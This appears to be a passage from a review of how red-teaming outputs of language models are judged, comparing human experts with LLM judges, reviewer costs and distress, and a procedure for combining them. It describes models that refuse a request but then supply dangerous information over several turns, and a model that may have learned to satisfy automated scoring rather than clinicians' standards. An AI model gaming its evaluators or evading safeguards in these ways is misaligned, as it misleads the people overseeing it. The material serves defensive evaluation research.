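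Useless instructions can look much like useful ones, since both may have numbered steps, technical vocabulary and a confident tone. An annotator without specialist training can tell that the model tried to answer, but a chemist can also tell whether an essential step is missing or the reply merely repeats a school textbook.

A non-expert can also overlook a harmful reply. For example, a model might refuse the main request but answer a routine-looking side question that a specialist would recognise as the hard part of the problem. Neither a non-expert nor a judge that checks for full compliance is likely to flag that reply.

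These are the opinions of people with relevant experience, not measurements, and it is a strong claim that only experts can do this work. It probably applies less to cybersecurity than to chemistry. A security team can run malicious code in an isolated environment to see whether it works, and a program can often record the result. Nobody can safely test a recipe for poison gas, so the opinion of several chemists may be the best standard available for assessing both human reviewers and automated judges.

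Experts don't have to review every model. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that small models probably have only rudimentary knowledge of these weapons and may not need testing for it.

### Harm that builds up over a conversation

One of the few interviewees who tested whole conversations told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that a model may refuse a direct request for dangerous information, then supply it over several turns if the user hides what they want. The researchers also cite an experiment in which certain models were 71% more vulnerable after five exchanges in English.

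Such harm can occur without an attacker. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite chatbots that flirt with users or use emotional persuasion, and continue after the user rejects them. A reviewer might approve any one of these messages but object to the twentieth in a row. The researchers therefore want evaluators to follow a conversation as it develops, so they can identify when it turns harmful.

OpenAI has worked on a similar problem in ChatGPT. Its *Helping people when they need it most* lists safeguards in long conversations among the things it needed to improve. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that an ordinary request can mean something different after earlier signs of distress, even signs in a separate conversation. OpenAI had a model write short notes, called safety summaries, about earlier messages that might matter. Psychiatrists and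 psychologists advised on when to create a summary, how much earlier context might be relevant, and how long ChatGPT should consider it.

In OpenAI's internal tests spanning several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 52% in cases where the user might hurt someone else. Within a single long conversation, the improvements were 50% and 16%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which would leave 40% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave 10%. The conversation summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so a reviewer who relied on them instead of the conversation would sometimes be misled.

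These results concern a chatbot's own replies, but a team could give an automated judge the same kind of context. A person who sees only the last message would also miss the danger. Harm that builds up over time is therefore a reason to review whole conversations. It is a reason to use human reviewers only if automated judges still do worse than people when both have the same material.

### The argument from emotional capacity

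The social media red teamer who told Ren and colleagues that robots "lack the emotional capacity" to understand harmful content gave a more basic reason for distrusting judges. He said it in a single sentence, but his argument seems to depend on these steps:

1. Some content is harmful because of the feelings it causes.
2. To detect such content, a judge has to understand those feelings.
3. Only someone who can feel can understand them.
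4. Software cannot feel.
5. People therefore have to do the detecting.

The first step is clearly true, and few practitioners would dispute the fourth. The third is the weakest, at least if "understand" means only what detection requires. A clinician who has never felt suicidal can still recognise that a patient is at risk of suicide from training, known warning signs and what the patient has said before. A program might learn to use the same signs, and close agreement with clinicians would be evidence that it had.

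Human raters have feelings, but they can still judge emotional tone poorly. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), trained experts, online workers and language models rated how empathic messages were. The online workers' agreement with the experts had a median kappa of only 0.33, ranging from 0.1 to 0.63 across aspects of empathy. They also gave higher ratings than the experts and the models. The researchers suggest that the workers lacked training in the theories of empathy behind the ratings. A team that hires online workers to judge emotional tone simply because they are human may get poor labels.

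The red teamer could reply that feelings matter more for noticing a new harm than for labelling a known one. A tester's discomfort at a model's response could draw attention to a problem missing from the judge's instructions. Studies of agreement show how well judges apply a harm criterion that people have already written, so they don't test this claim.

### Automated judges compared with clinicians

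The most detailed comparison comes from Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. They had language models play users, based on ten profiles written by clinicians, in 90 conversations with three chatbots. Three of a group of six psychologists and therapists independently rated each conversation. They assessed whether the chatbot detected a possible suicide risk, asked about it, guided the user towards human help, was supportive, and kept within the limits of what an AI should do. Four LLM judges then answered the same 30 detailed items as the clinicians.

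Agreement among the clinicians was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa. The judges' agreement with the clinicians' majority view ranged from 0.77 to 0.82. A majority view is easier to agree with than one clinician's view because it removes some individual mistakes, so the slightly higher scores are not evidence that the judges were better than the clinicians.

The published counts allow a fairer comparison. Each of the 90 conversations had five ratings, and each rating can be compared across three pairs of clinicians, for a total of 1,350 comparisons. The two clinicians disagreed in 229 of these. GPT-4o, the judge in the main analysis, disagreed with an individual clinician in 232 out of 1,350 comparisons. Both rates are about 17%, so on this test the judge agreed with the clinicians about as often as they agreed with each other.

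The judges were weaker at finding the most dangerous replies. Their sensitivity was between 77% and 85%, so even the best missed about one in seven of the replies that clinicians rated "High Potential for Harm". Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest sensitivity despite agreeing most with the clinicians overall, so a team that chose its judge by overall agreement could have picked the one that missed the most of these replies. GPT-5.2 had the highest sensitivity, with slightly lower overall agreement.

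Across all pairs of judge and clinician ratings, GPT-4o as the judge underestimated a serious risk 61 times and overestimated one 53 times, so a team shouldn't assume that its mistakes will be on the safe side. Bentley and colleagues say that when the judge disagreed with clinicians, it was most often more cautious. That is true of the most common single disagreement, in which GPT-4o rated the potential for harm as high and the clinician's rating was best practice.

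The study gives less reason to worry about unstable scores. Each judge rated all the conversations five times, and its agreement with itself was between 0.92 and 0.98.

It is weaker evidence about users who only hint at what they feel. The judge agreed more closely with clinicians when the user was in immediate danger and talked openly about it. The clinicians found how the simulated users communicated only somewhat realistic, and their ratings of how openly a user spoke matched the intended level just 36.5% of the time. Agreement also varied by chatbot, from 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o to 0.71 for those with Gemini 3, though there were only 30 of each.

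All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that develops the test, and had trained together on its rating form. The high agreement therefore shows that a judge can apply these criteria much as the company's clinicians do. Clinicians elsewhere might want different criteria.

Other comparisons are harder to interpret. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) used a jury of language models to score AI systems that talk to patients. The jury came within one point of clinicians in 79% of ratings for clinical safety and 93% for the quality of conversation. However, its safety scores were on average 0.95 points lower than the clinicians', and a jury that was always exactly one point too strict would score 100% on this measure of agreement. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) separately measures whether a judge ranks responses in the same order as clinicians, whether its scores match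 theirs, and whether it is systematically lenient. It also averages scores over many conversations, which is useful for comparing chatbots but can hide a bad mistake in one conversation.

The results of *MHSafeEval* (2026) are less favourable to the judge. Two experts labelled about 90 samples of mental health counselling as harmful or not, and a language model agreed with them on 78% to 87%. Kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39, which implies that chance alone would have produced roughly 64% to 80% agreement, although the paper describes the alignment as strong.

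Bentley and colleagues' judges may have done better because they answered specific questions, such as whether the chatbot had provided a crisis line, whereas the judge in *MHSafeEval* rated how severe the harm was. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. If the specific questions are the reason, a team could improve its judge by asking clinicians to break their criteria into small, checkable items.

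*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) took a similar approach to replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Clinical psychologists and psychiatrists helped write the criteria, and human raters then applied them with substantial agreement. A single LLM judge matched the raters' consensus well enough to look viable, and did slightly better than a jury of several models. But the researchers left using domain experts as raters to future work, so it is still unknown whether clinicians would have reached the same verdicts.

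OpenAI has used both clinicians and automated scoring to test ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that over 170 clinicians helped with the work, and that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses. Both methods found that an updated GPT-5 gave fewer undesired responses, but the size of the improvement differed. The automated column below is calculated from the compliance rates that OpenAI published:

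| Subject of the conversation | Reduction by automated scoring, against the earlier GPT-5 | Reduction by expert ratings, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 94% | 42% |

The different starting models make the gap more puzzling. OpenAI had already said that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, so one would expect the improvement over GPT-4o to be larger. The two methods may have used different conversations, or the experts may have been stricter. OpenAI also used the same detailed guides to train the model and to track its performance, so the new model may have learned to meet the automated scoring criteria better than it meets clinicians' standards.

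The experts agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of responses, and in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rating 360 responses agreed poorly. Some of the gap could therefore come from the choice of experts. To find out how much comes from the automated scoring, OpenAI would need several experts to rate the same responses that the software scored.

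## What human review costs and where it goes wrong

Most red teams can't afford to have several experts rate every response, and the experts might still disagree. Reviewers get tired, misjudge subjects they know little about, and sometimes work for managers who don't want to hear about problems. These weaknesses limit how far anyone can trust the human labels used to check automated judges.

### Time and money

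Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed someone who had helped run the competition that produced more than two million chats. A single reply may take only half a minute to read, but a whole chat takes longer. At one minute per chat, reading them all would take about 33,000 hours, or about 17 years of full-time work for one person. It would cost about $4.6 million at the rate for expert red teamers in *Render Before Reading*, which is nearly $140 an hour.

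Reviewing by hand is practical on a smaller scale. At the 2024 DEF CON event, judges graded every report. According to CSET, a flaw had to depart significantly from the model's own documentation, and participants had to prove statistically that their prompts were likely to produce bad outputs. The judges therefore read documented claims instead of raw chats, and grading still took them a weekend of nonstop work.

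Having a second person label every item doubles the work. For *SalamahBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for Arabic language models, two annotators labelled the same 500 prompts and agreed on whether a prompt was harmful 94.4% of the time. A single annotator then labelled each of the other 10,254 prompts. Labelling everything twice would have taken 21,508 labels instead of 11,254. If the rate of disagreement stayed the same, a second annotator would have disputed about 570 of the single labels, but nobody knows which ones. That may be acceptable in exchange for roughly halving the work.

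### Mistakes by reviewers

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed a doctoral student in South Korea who had paid Mechanical Turk workers to check a classifier. The student said that anonymous workers may rush through the task to earn money faster. Most of the other interviewees saw no serious drawback in their own choice of annotators, although few had selection criteria and none had involved experts from outside computing in red teaming. Quizzes and spot checks, like those in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, can catch carelessness.

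Repeat labelling and second annotators are less likely to catch errors caused by a lack of knowledge. Wan and colleagues noticed while labelling that an annotator with programming experience can judge whether code would work, but may have no idea whether a claim about the history of an unfamiliar country is false, and may accept a fabrication as plausible. Labelling the item again won't help if the annotator still doesn't know the facts, and a colleague with the same background may well make the same mistake. Looking up each claim would help, but it would take far more than a minute.

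When harmful outputs are rare, even a few labeling mistakes can make a good automated judge look bad. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, and a reviewer mislabels 5% of the harmful outputs and 5% of the harmless ones at random. The reviewer will label 95 of the harmful outputs and 45 of the harmless ones as harmful, or 140 in total. A perfect judge would flag all 100 harmful outputs, but only 95 of them are among the reviewer's 140. Its measured sensitivity would be 95/140, or 68%, so it would seem to miss about a third of the harmful outputs even though it missed none. Some of the low sensitivities that researchers have measured for automated judges may therefore be partly due to label errors.

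### How often reviewers agree

In recent studies where people labelled the same material for harm, agreement ranged from almost perfect to little better than chance. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), two evaluators labelled responses in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), two graders assessed replies from medical language models, including replies to prompts in Hausa. *DisaBench* (2026) covers harm to disabled people. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated responses to prompts with and without images. The table also includes two studies described earlier.

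| Study | What people labelled | Agreement on harm |
|---|---|---|
| *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* | Responses in three languages | Kappa from .66 to .98, depending on the model and language |
| *SalamahBench* | Arabic prompts | 94%, kappa .82 |
| *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* | Pairs of prompts and responses | 93%, kappa .66 |
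| *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* | Responses to text and image prompts | Alpha from .53 to .82, depending on the model |
| *DisaBench* | Responses concerning disability | 27% of pairs disputed, average kappa .31 |
| *Safety That Does Not Transfer* | Medical replies | 83%, kappa .22 |

The kappa for the medical replies is low partly because the graders flagged so few as harmful. Given the published figures, they would have agreed on about 78% of the replies by chance, so their actual agreement of 83% was only slightly better. But the researchers also looked at the 22 replies on which the graders disagreed and found a single cause. One grader judged only what a reply said, while the other also flagged replies that failed to give urgent guidance to someone who needed it. If a reply to a person with chest pain gave sound general advice but never told them to go to hospital, the first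 grader would pass it and the second would flag it. The instructions allowed both readings, so neither grader had made a mistake.

A clearer rule would have prevented that disagreement, but other disagreements reflect differences in what people have experienced. When the *DisaBench* annotators rated prompts, each gave the highest ratings to the kinds of harm closest to their own experience of disability. When they rated responses, they agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping. They agreed little about erasure, which means treating a group as if it didn't exist (kappa = .18), and hardly at all about pity (.09). *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders did.

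Adding reviewers helps correct careless mistakes, because different people tend to make different ones, but it is a poor way to settle a difference of values. If two annotators find a pitying reply kind and a third, who has received such pity for years, finds it demeaning, a majority vote discards the third opinion. A team that records the disagreement and the reasons for it can at least decide whose view should count for its product.

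Some outputs are also harder for raters to agree on. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), the raters agreed much more about GPT-4o (alpha = .82) than about Claude Sonnet 3.5 (.53). *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which covers eight model releases, reports more disagreement about GPT-5 and the Claude Sonnet models than about GPT-4o, and attributes it to ambiguous outputs rather than careless annotators. That is plausible, since careless annotators would probably be careless about every model. But alpha tends to fall when most outputs get similar ratings, so part of the gap in the 2025 study may be a statistical artifact. The 2026 study guards against this by adding a measure designed for lopsided ratings.

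### Whether human labels should be the standard

When people disagree this much, it may seem arbitrary to call an automated judge wrong whenever it disagrees with a person. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, the Gemini judge agreed with one annotator more closely than the two annotators agreed with each other. Bentley and colleagues' judge disagreed with individual clinicians about as often as the clinicians disagreed with each other.

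*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compares how often GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 gave a unanimous label with how often three human annotators did. The models, which were all given the same detailed written definitions of harm, were unanimous more often in all three categories of harm. The researchers also examined the 91 cases in which most of the models disagreed with most of the annotators about intent, and found two kinds of mistake that the annotators made systematically. They thought better training would probably reduce one of these. When a definition changes, a model only needs to be given the new text, but the researchers thought that retraining every group of annotators each time would cost too much.

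This is good evidence that models can apply detailed definitions more consistently than some annotators, but weaker evidence that the models' labels are right, because different models can make the same mistake. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, GPT-4o's labels matched those of two other companies' models more often than they matched a human annotator's. The researchers also found the annotators' mistakes by rechecking the disputed cases, which is slow, careful human review too.

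Someone also has to decide whether the definitions describe the right harms. If a definition doesn't cover failing to give urgent medical guidance, three models may all pass a reply that leaves someone at home with a heart attack. Adding more models that apply the same definition won't reveal the gap.

Wan and colleagues describe the rule behind their labels rather than treating the labels as the truth, so readers who prefer another rule can see where their verdicts would differ. They also recommend that researchers report the annotators' relevant expertise. Human labels used this way can show whether a judge follows a stated criterion, even though another reviewer might reasonably have chosen a different criterion.

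Disagreement about individual outputs also matters less for some comparisons. The two graders of medical replies disagreed about harm, but when the second rated the models' Hausa replies without seeing the first's ratings, the most advanced model still scored far better than the others. A team could rely on that result to choose between those models, but not to decide whether to fix one particular reply.

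### Distress, and who bears it

Review can harm the people who do it. A university researcher told Ren and colleagues that extensive, repetitive labelling can damage mental and physical health, and compared it to spending an hour or two as a subject in a psychological experiment. Most companies in the study offered their red teamers no formal psychological support. A contractor said his company gave some guidance in meetings, but that "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". Colleagues supported each other informally or endured the strain.

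Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red teaming can strain people in ways that moderating social media does not. Moderators mostly look at material other people have made, while a red teamer may have to adopt the outlook and coded language of a white supremacist, get the model to produce racist material, document it, and start again. Pendse and colleagues think this can cause moral injury, the guilt or shame people feel after taking part in something that violates their values. They cite research and press reports in which red teamers describe nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder.

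Knowing that the other party is software may not fully protect reviewers from stress. Pendse and colleagues cite an experiment in which people had to give electric shocks to a virtual learner whenever she answered incorrectly. The participants knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress. The reaction was weaker, though still present, when she communicated only by text.

How many red teamers suffer lasting harm is much less certain. Pendse and colleagues rely heavily on comparisons with moderators, soldiers and slaughterhouse workers, whose jobs clearly differ from red teaming. They also acknowledge that red teamers in an Anthropic study felt positively about their tasks. But their conclusion that employers should treat the risk as a workplace safety issue doesn't depend on every red teamer being affected.

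The burden can also shift from one group of workers to another. A woman who red teams for an e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that when she joined, most of the people testing for AI-generated pornography were men. A senior colleague who had resigned told her that looking at the material had affected his sex life, and a manager said the work could harm the men's physical health. Managers gradually replaced the men with women, whom they considered more "stable" and less likely to quit, until women did all of this work. Managers also assigned new female red teamers to it. She added that people in meetings felt less awkward when a woman presented the material than when a man did.

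This is one woman's account of one company, and Ren and colleagues interviewed only one other woman, so it doesn't show how common the practice is. But it is a clear example of a company responding to men's distress by giving the work to women, when it could have made the work safer for everyone.

Testing a model for bias can also harm people who belong to the group it insults. Kim and colleagues recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom employers and others often look down on, and asked them to provoke a language model into repeating stereotypes about them. The participants used their experience of discrimination to find bias, but they reported stress and negative thoughts about their own group. The work also increased their sense of agency, because they saw themselves as protecting others.

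Kim and colleagues took precautions that an ordinary employer might not. They warned applicants about the content and excluded seven who showed signs of trauma. Each participant received $38 for a single session of two to two and a half hours. The results may therefore understate the strain on people who do such work every day. Paying members of affected groups to review outputs can improve the labels, but the team then becomes responsible for looking after the reviewers.

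The university researcher also described a circular problem. People label harmful content mainly to train automated labelling tools, so he said that asking whether those tools can protect red teamers is like asking about "the chicken or the egg". A good tool can still reduce the total harm, because a team might label a few thousand examples and then use the tool on millions of outputs. But the people who label those examples see a high proportion of harmful material, because a training set needs plenty of it. Someone will also have to label more examples whenever the team adds a new category of harm or changes a definition.

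### Findings that managers don't want

A reviewer can be accurate and well supported but still unable to get anything fixed. The contractor whose boss hinted that the defending engineers should win told Ren and colleagues that the boss wanted to avoid "a lot of potential trouble later on". The boss had also suggested at the start of the project that the red team shouldn't be too harsh.

Another contractor described a test of weather prediction software. His team got in through a backdoor, paused the sensors linked to the AI system and generated entertaining false disaster warnings. The leadership at first thought the warnings could promote the product on social media, but later became furious, ordered the attacks to stop and, according to the contractor, wanted the defenders to win. The red team had found a flaw in the basic design that the defenders could not fix.

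More reviewers wouldn't have solved either problem, because the managers objected to the red team's findings. This kind of pressure could also affect the labels if reviewers learn to pass borderline outputs to avoid an argument. Managers can't pressure an automated judge this way, but a manager who wants a better result can choose a more lenient cutoff or a different judge.

Ren and colleagues recommend starting red teaming early in development, while the design is still changing and fixes cost less. They think this would also make red teamers seem less disruptive. An outside requirement may help too. One interviewee tested a make-up and clothing try-on app whose early results fell short of Apple's App Store requirements. She said this put the team under a lot of pressure, but the company presumably had to fix the problem before it could release the app there.

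### Automation that supports reviewers

Zhang and colleagues accept that review is expensive and can harm people, but they argue that replacing reviewers would repeat a mistake made in content moderation. As harmful posts multiplied, social media platforms hired people to review them, then turned to automation to cut costs and process more posts. Zhang and colleagues say it is unclear whether automation made moderation more effective. It may also have made the job harsher, because companies expected moderators to work faster without giving them more support. Many moderators quit, and some brought class-action lawsuits.

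They propose three principles for doing better. One is that automation should make reviewers more proficient instead of just increasing the number of outputs they process. For example, a tool could train new reviewers on material that gradually becomes more severe, or generate variations on experts' prompts. *Bridging the Scale Gap* (2026) generates such variations to test image generators, using human red teamers' prompts as seeds for a larger automated test.

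The principle of agency means reviewers should keep control over important decisions. A tool could flag obvious violations and leave the subtle cases to people, or make realistic images less distressing by turning them into drawings. Zhang and colleagues warn that poor tools can take that control away. For instance, users and content creators worry that moderation systems may wrongly flag acceptable posts about LGBTQ+ subjects. These errors could leave moderators with much more to review and less time for real violations.

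A test is adaptable if it can respond to new threats and local circumstances. Zhang and colleagues mention automated systems that removed permitted pictures of women breastfeeding, and Facebook's failure to detect hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar. They want teams to combine large automated tests with case-by-case review by people who know the setting.

Some of these ideas come from *AURA* (2024), earlier research by Zhang and several of the same colleagues on people who work with harmful content. It recommends individual support with wellbeing, tools, recruitment and retention, and says that organisations should actively promote this support at every level instead of merely offering it. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop on the same problem at CHI, a human-computer interaction conference. The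 workshop's goals included libraries of test scenarios and methods for calibrating automated tests against human expertise.

Zhang and colleagues make a reasonable case, but they argue from history and don't measure whether any of their proposed tools improves reviewers' work or health. The comparison with moderation also has limits. A platform has to decide what to do about each post because a real person wrote it and others may see it. A red team can learn a lot from a sample of its outputs, so it doesn't have to push reviewers to read everything.

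Letting software handle the obvious cases may also spare reviewers less than it seems. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, the judges disagreed on only 112 of 1,040 outputs, but those included 39 of the 48 harmful ones. A person who read only the disputed outputs would read 89% fewer outputs but only 19% fewer harmful ones. About one in three would be harmful, compared with one in twenty in the full set. Exposure to harmful outputs would fall further for an attack that usually succeeded, because the judges would agree on more of them. But a manager who measured the strain by the number of outputs read would badly underestimate it, and might raise the daily quota because reviewers had less to read.

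## Dividing the work between tools and reviewers

A team can save a lot of time by having people read only the outputs on which automated judges disagree, but it has to check the judges first. In the procedure below, people define the harm and label a sample, and the judges then evaluate every output. People then read the outputs where the judges are most likely to be wrong or where a mistake would be most serious. The steps come from several papers, none of which tests the whole sequence.

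One of the people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed used a shorter sequence of machine, rules and then human review, which he took from a competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. This saves people's time, but it is risky if each stage passes on only what it flags. If the machine and the rules each catch 90% of the harmful outputs that reach them, only 81% will reach a person, and the rest will go unnoticed. People therefore need to do some work before the machine starts, and later read some of the outputs it did not flag.

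### Write the harm criterion

The main choice is whether to count every reply that does what the request asked, or only replies that could cause harm. A team can also vary the rule by severity, as Wan and colleagues did. Their annotator first labelled 520 responses from an earlier run, used that experience to write the rule, and fixed it before labelling the study's 1,040 responses. A pilot like this reveals awkward cases early, such as a reply that refuses and then complies, or one that does harm by leaving something out. Fixing the rule after the pilot stops reviewers from gradually changing it to suit the results.

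The team also has to decide what it is counting. *Comparison requires valid measurement* recommends stating which requests the test is meant to represent, what the attacker is allowed to do, and what counts as success, including whether an attack gets one attempt or fifty.

A criterion can be clear but unsuitable. In the same paper's hypothetical example, researchers define an undesirable reply as one containing the word "hibiscus". Every judge would agree on the verdicts, but the test would not measure safety. More commonly, teams fail to define a criterion and adopt whichever one is built into the judge. They may not discover until much later that the judge does not check for the harm they care about.

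### Label a sample from the same target and attacks

People who know enough about the harm then label a sample of outputs from the model and attacks under test. They shouldn't see the judges' verdicts while labelling. Wan and colleagues' labelling screen showed the request, the full response and the criterion, and the annotator could mark a response as unsure and return to it later.

A random sample of outputs represents the whole batch but contains few harmful ones if harm is rare. At the 4.6% rate in Wan and colleagues' study, 200 random outputs would include about nine harmful ones. If a judge flagged eight of the nine, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 98%. The team can add outputs that are more likely to be harmful, but it should record how it chose them and keep them separate from the random sample when estimating how common harm is.

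A common mistake is to label only the outputs that a judge has flagged, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* did. This leaves all of the judge's misses undetected.

### Test several judges on the sample

The team can now run several judges on the labelled outputs and compare their sensitivity and specificity. The best choice depends on how the team uses the flags. In the eight-judge study, Llama Guard 3 missed three harmful outputs and raised 20 false alarms, while the best GPT-4o prompt missed nine and raised eight. If people are going to read every flag, Llama Guard 3 is the better choice, because they can dismiss its extra false alarms in a few minutes but wouldn't notice the extra harmful outputs that the GPT-4o prompt misses. If a flag automatically blocks a release, the team might prefer the judge with fewer false alarms.

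If a judge gives scores, the team also has to choose a cutoff. It should choose the cutoff on one part of the labelled sample and measure the errors on another, because a cutoff chosen to fit particular outputs will look better on them than on new ones. The same applies to choosing the best of eight judges. A judge that catches 45 of 48 harmful outputs may be no better than one that catches 41, and chance has probably raised the top judge's result a little.

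*A Coin Flip for Safety* also offers a set of hard cases called JudgeStressTest. It contains 971 human-labeled outputs, each of which at most one of the paper's judges classified correctly. A team can use it to look for a judge's weaknesses, but not to estimate its ordinary accuracy. Because the mistakes of the paper's judges determined the set's contents, it is also unfair to them, and a new judge may do better simply by making different mistakes.

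### Read the disputed and the severe outputs

In Wan and colleagues' study, all eight judges passed 918 outputs, all eight flagged 10, and they disagreed on the other 112. If people had read only the disputed outputs and the unanimous flags, they would have read 122 of the 1,040 outputs, or about 12%. At half a minute each, that would have taken about an hour, compared with nearly nine hours for the full set.

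They would also have found at least 45 of the 48 outputs labelled harmful, because Llama Guard 3, one of the eight judges, flagged all but three of them.

This result is mostly due to Llama Guard 3. Reviewers who read only the 65 outputs it flagged would have found 45 harmful ones in about half the time, and the other 57 outputs could have added at most three. But a team can't know which judge to rely on until it has labelled a sample. A team that relied on the HarmBench classifier instead would have found only 27 of the 48 harmful outputs. Running several judges protects a team against having chosen a poor one. Once the team has used the labels to identify a good judge, it may be able to drop most of the others.

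The method may not work as well for subtle harms. Wan and colleagues took their prompts from AdvBench, which consists of open requests for things like bomb instructions and fake news, so at least one judge usually flagged the reply when a model complied. A kind reply to a suicidal user that leaves out a crisis line contains nothing obviously wrong. A phrase matcher would flag it, but only because it flags every reply without a refusal phrase. In a test made up of ordinary conversations, it would flag nearly every output, so people would again have to read almost everything. If the team removed the phrase matcher, the remaining judges might all pass the reply, and no person would review it.

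*A Coin Flip for Safety* shows that judges share mistakes. For several of the requests, the judges were nearly unanimous and still usually disagreed with the human labels. The researchers also tested each of the four judges on the outputs that the other three got wrong. At least three of the four were right on 30% or less of these outputs, though they were right on just over half of the whole set. If their mistakes had been independent, their accuracy would have been about the same on both. These figures mix misses with false alarms, and another judge had already flagged every output, so they don't show how often all the judges would pass a harmful reply.

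People should therefore also read outputs on the most severe subjects, even when every judge passes them. The team should select these outputs by the subject of the request or scenario rather than by a judge's severity score, because a judge that misinterprets a reply will probably get its severity wrong too.

There may be more disputed outputs than people can read. *A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes a score for how far the judges agree, which a team could use to put them in order. If a share p of the judges flags an output, the score is:

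agreement = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With eight judges, a four-to-four split gets an agreement score of 0, a seven-to-one split about 0.46, and a unanimous verdict 1. Reviewers who start with the lowest scores see the outputs the judges disagree on most. But the dissenter in a seven-to-one split may be the only judge whose list of harms covers the problem, so it makes sense to sort by severity first and use the agreement score only to order outputs of similar severity.

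### Sample what the judges passed

To look for harms that all the judges missed, people have to read some of the outputs that all of them passed. Suppose they read 300 of these, chosen at random, and find nothing harmful. If a share r of the passed outputs were harmful, the chance of such a clean sample would be:

(1 − r)³⁰⁰

This is about 5% when r is 1%, so the sample is good evidence that the rate isn't much above 1%, but it can't rule out a rate just below that. The competition produced over two million chats. If the judges had passed nearly all of them, 1% would be about 20,000 harmful chats.

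This limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean outputs. To bring it down to 0.1%, people would have to read about 3,000 chats without finding a harmful one. At a minute per chat, that would take 50 hours instead of five, and the result would still allow for about 2,000 harmful chats among the two million.

Reviewers' mistakes raise the limit. If they recognise only 80% of the harmful outputs they read, finding none in a sample of 300 still allows for a harmful-output rate of about 1.25%. A sample can also miss rare failures in a much smaller batch. If three of the 918 outputs that passed unanimously were harmful, a random sample of 300 would include none of them about 30% of the time.

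A team can add a second sample from places where it suspects the judges are weak, such as long conversations or a less common language. Simply pooling this with the random sample would exaggerate how common misses are.

Finding one miss is useful because others may have the same cause. Most of the responses that OpenAI Moderation missed in the eight-judge study answered requests for misinformation, so a reviewer who found one could have searched for others among requests on the same subject. A common mistake is to count the miss without looking for similar ones.

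### Correct the rate

Some red teaming exercises don't need a rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* notes that red teaming can also provide examples of undesirable behaviour without measuring how common it is. A team that only wants to find faults to fix can use the outputs its reviewers have confirmed and skip this step.

If reviewers read every flagged output and a random sample of the rest, they can estimate the rate of harmful outputs without knowing the judges' error rates. Suppose they confirm 45 harmful outputs among the 122 flagged in the example, then find one more in a random 300 of the other 918. That one represents about three (918/300), so the estimate is 48 out of 1,040, or 4.6%.

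In a very large exercise, people can't read every flag, so the team needs to correct the judge's rate instead. This means working backwards from the formula for the rate that a judge reports (the observed rate), which adds its false alarms to the harmful outputs it catches. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

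Subtracting the last term and dividing gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Llama Guard 3 flagged 65 of the 1,040 outputs, or 6.25%. Its sensitivity was 45/48, or 93.75%, and its specificity was 972/992, or about 97.98%:

true rate = (0.0625 + 0.9798 − 1) / (0.9375 + 0.9798 − 1) = 0.0423 / 0.9173 ≈ 4.6%

This necessarily equals the rate by the human labels, because the error rates came from the same outputs. The example therefore checks the arithmetic but doesn't show that the method works on new data.

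Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. They also give a confidence interval that allows for having measured the judge's errors on a limited number of labels. Apart from small adjustments, it is the corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

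Here p is the observed rate in a batch of n outputs, t is the corrected rate, and s and c are the sensitivity and specificity. The team has labelled m₁ harmful outputs and m₀ harmless ones to measure s and c.

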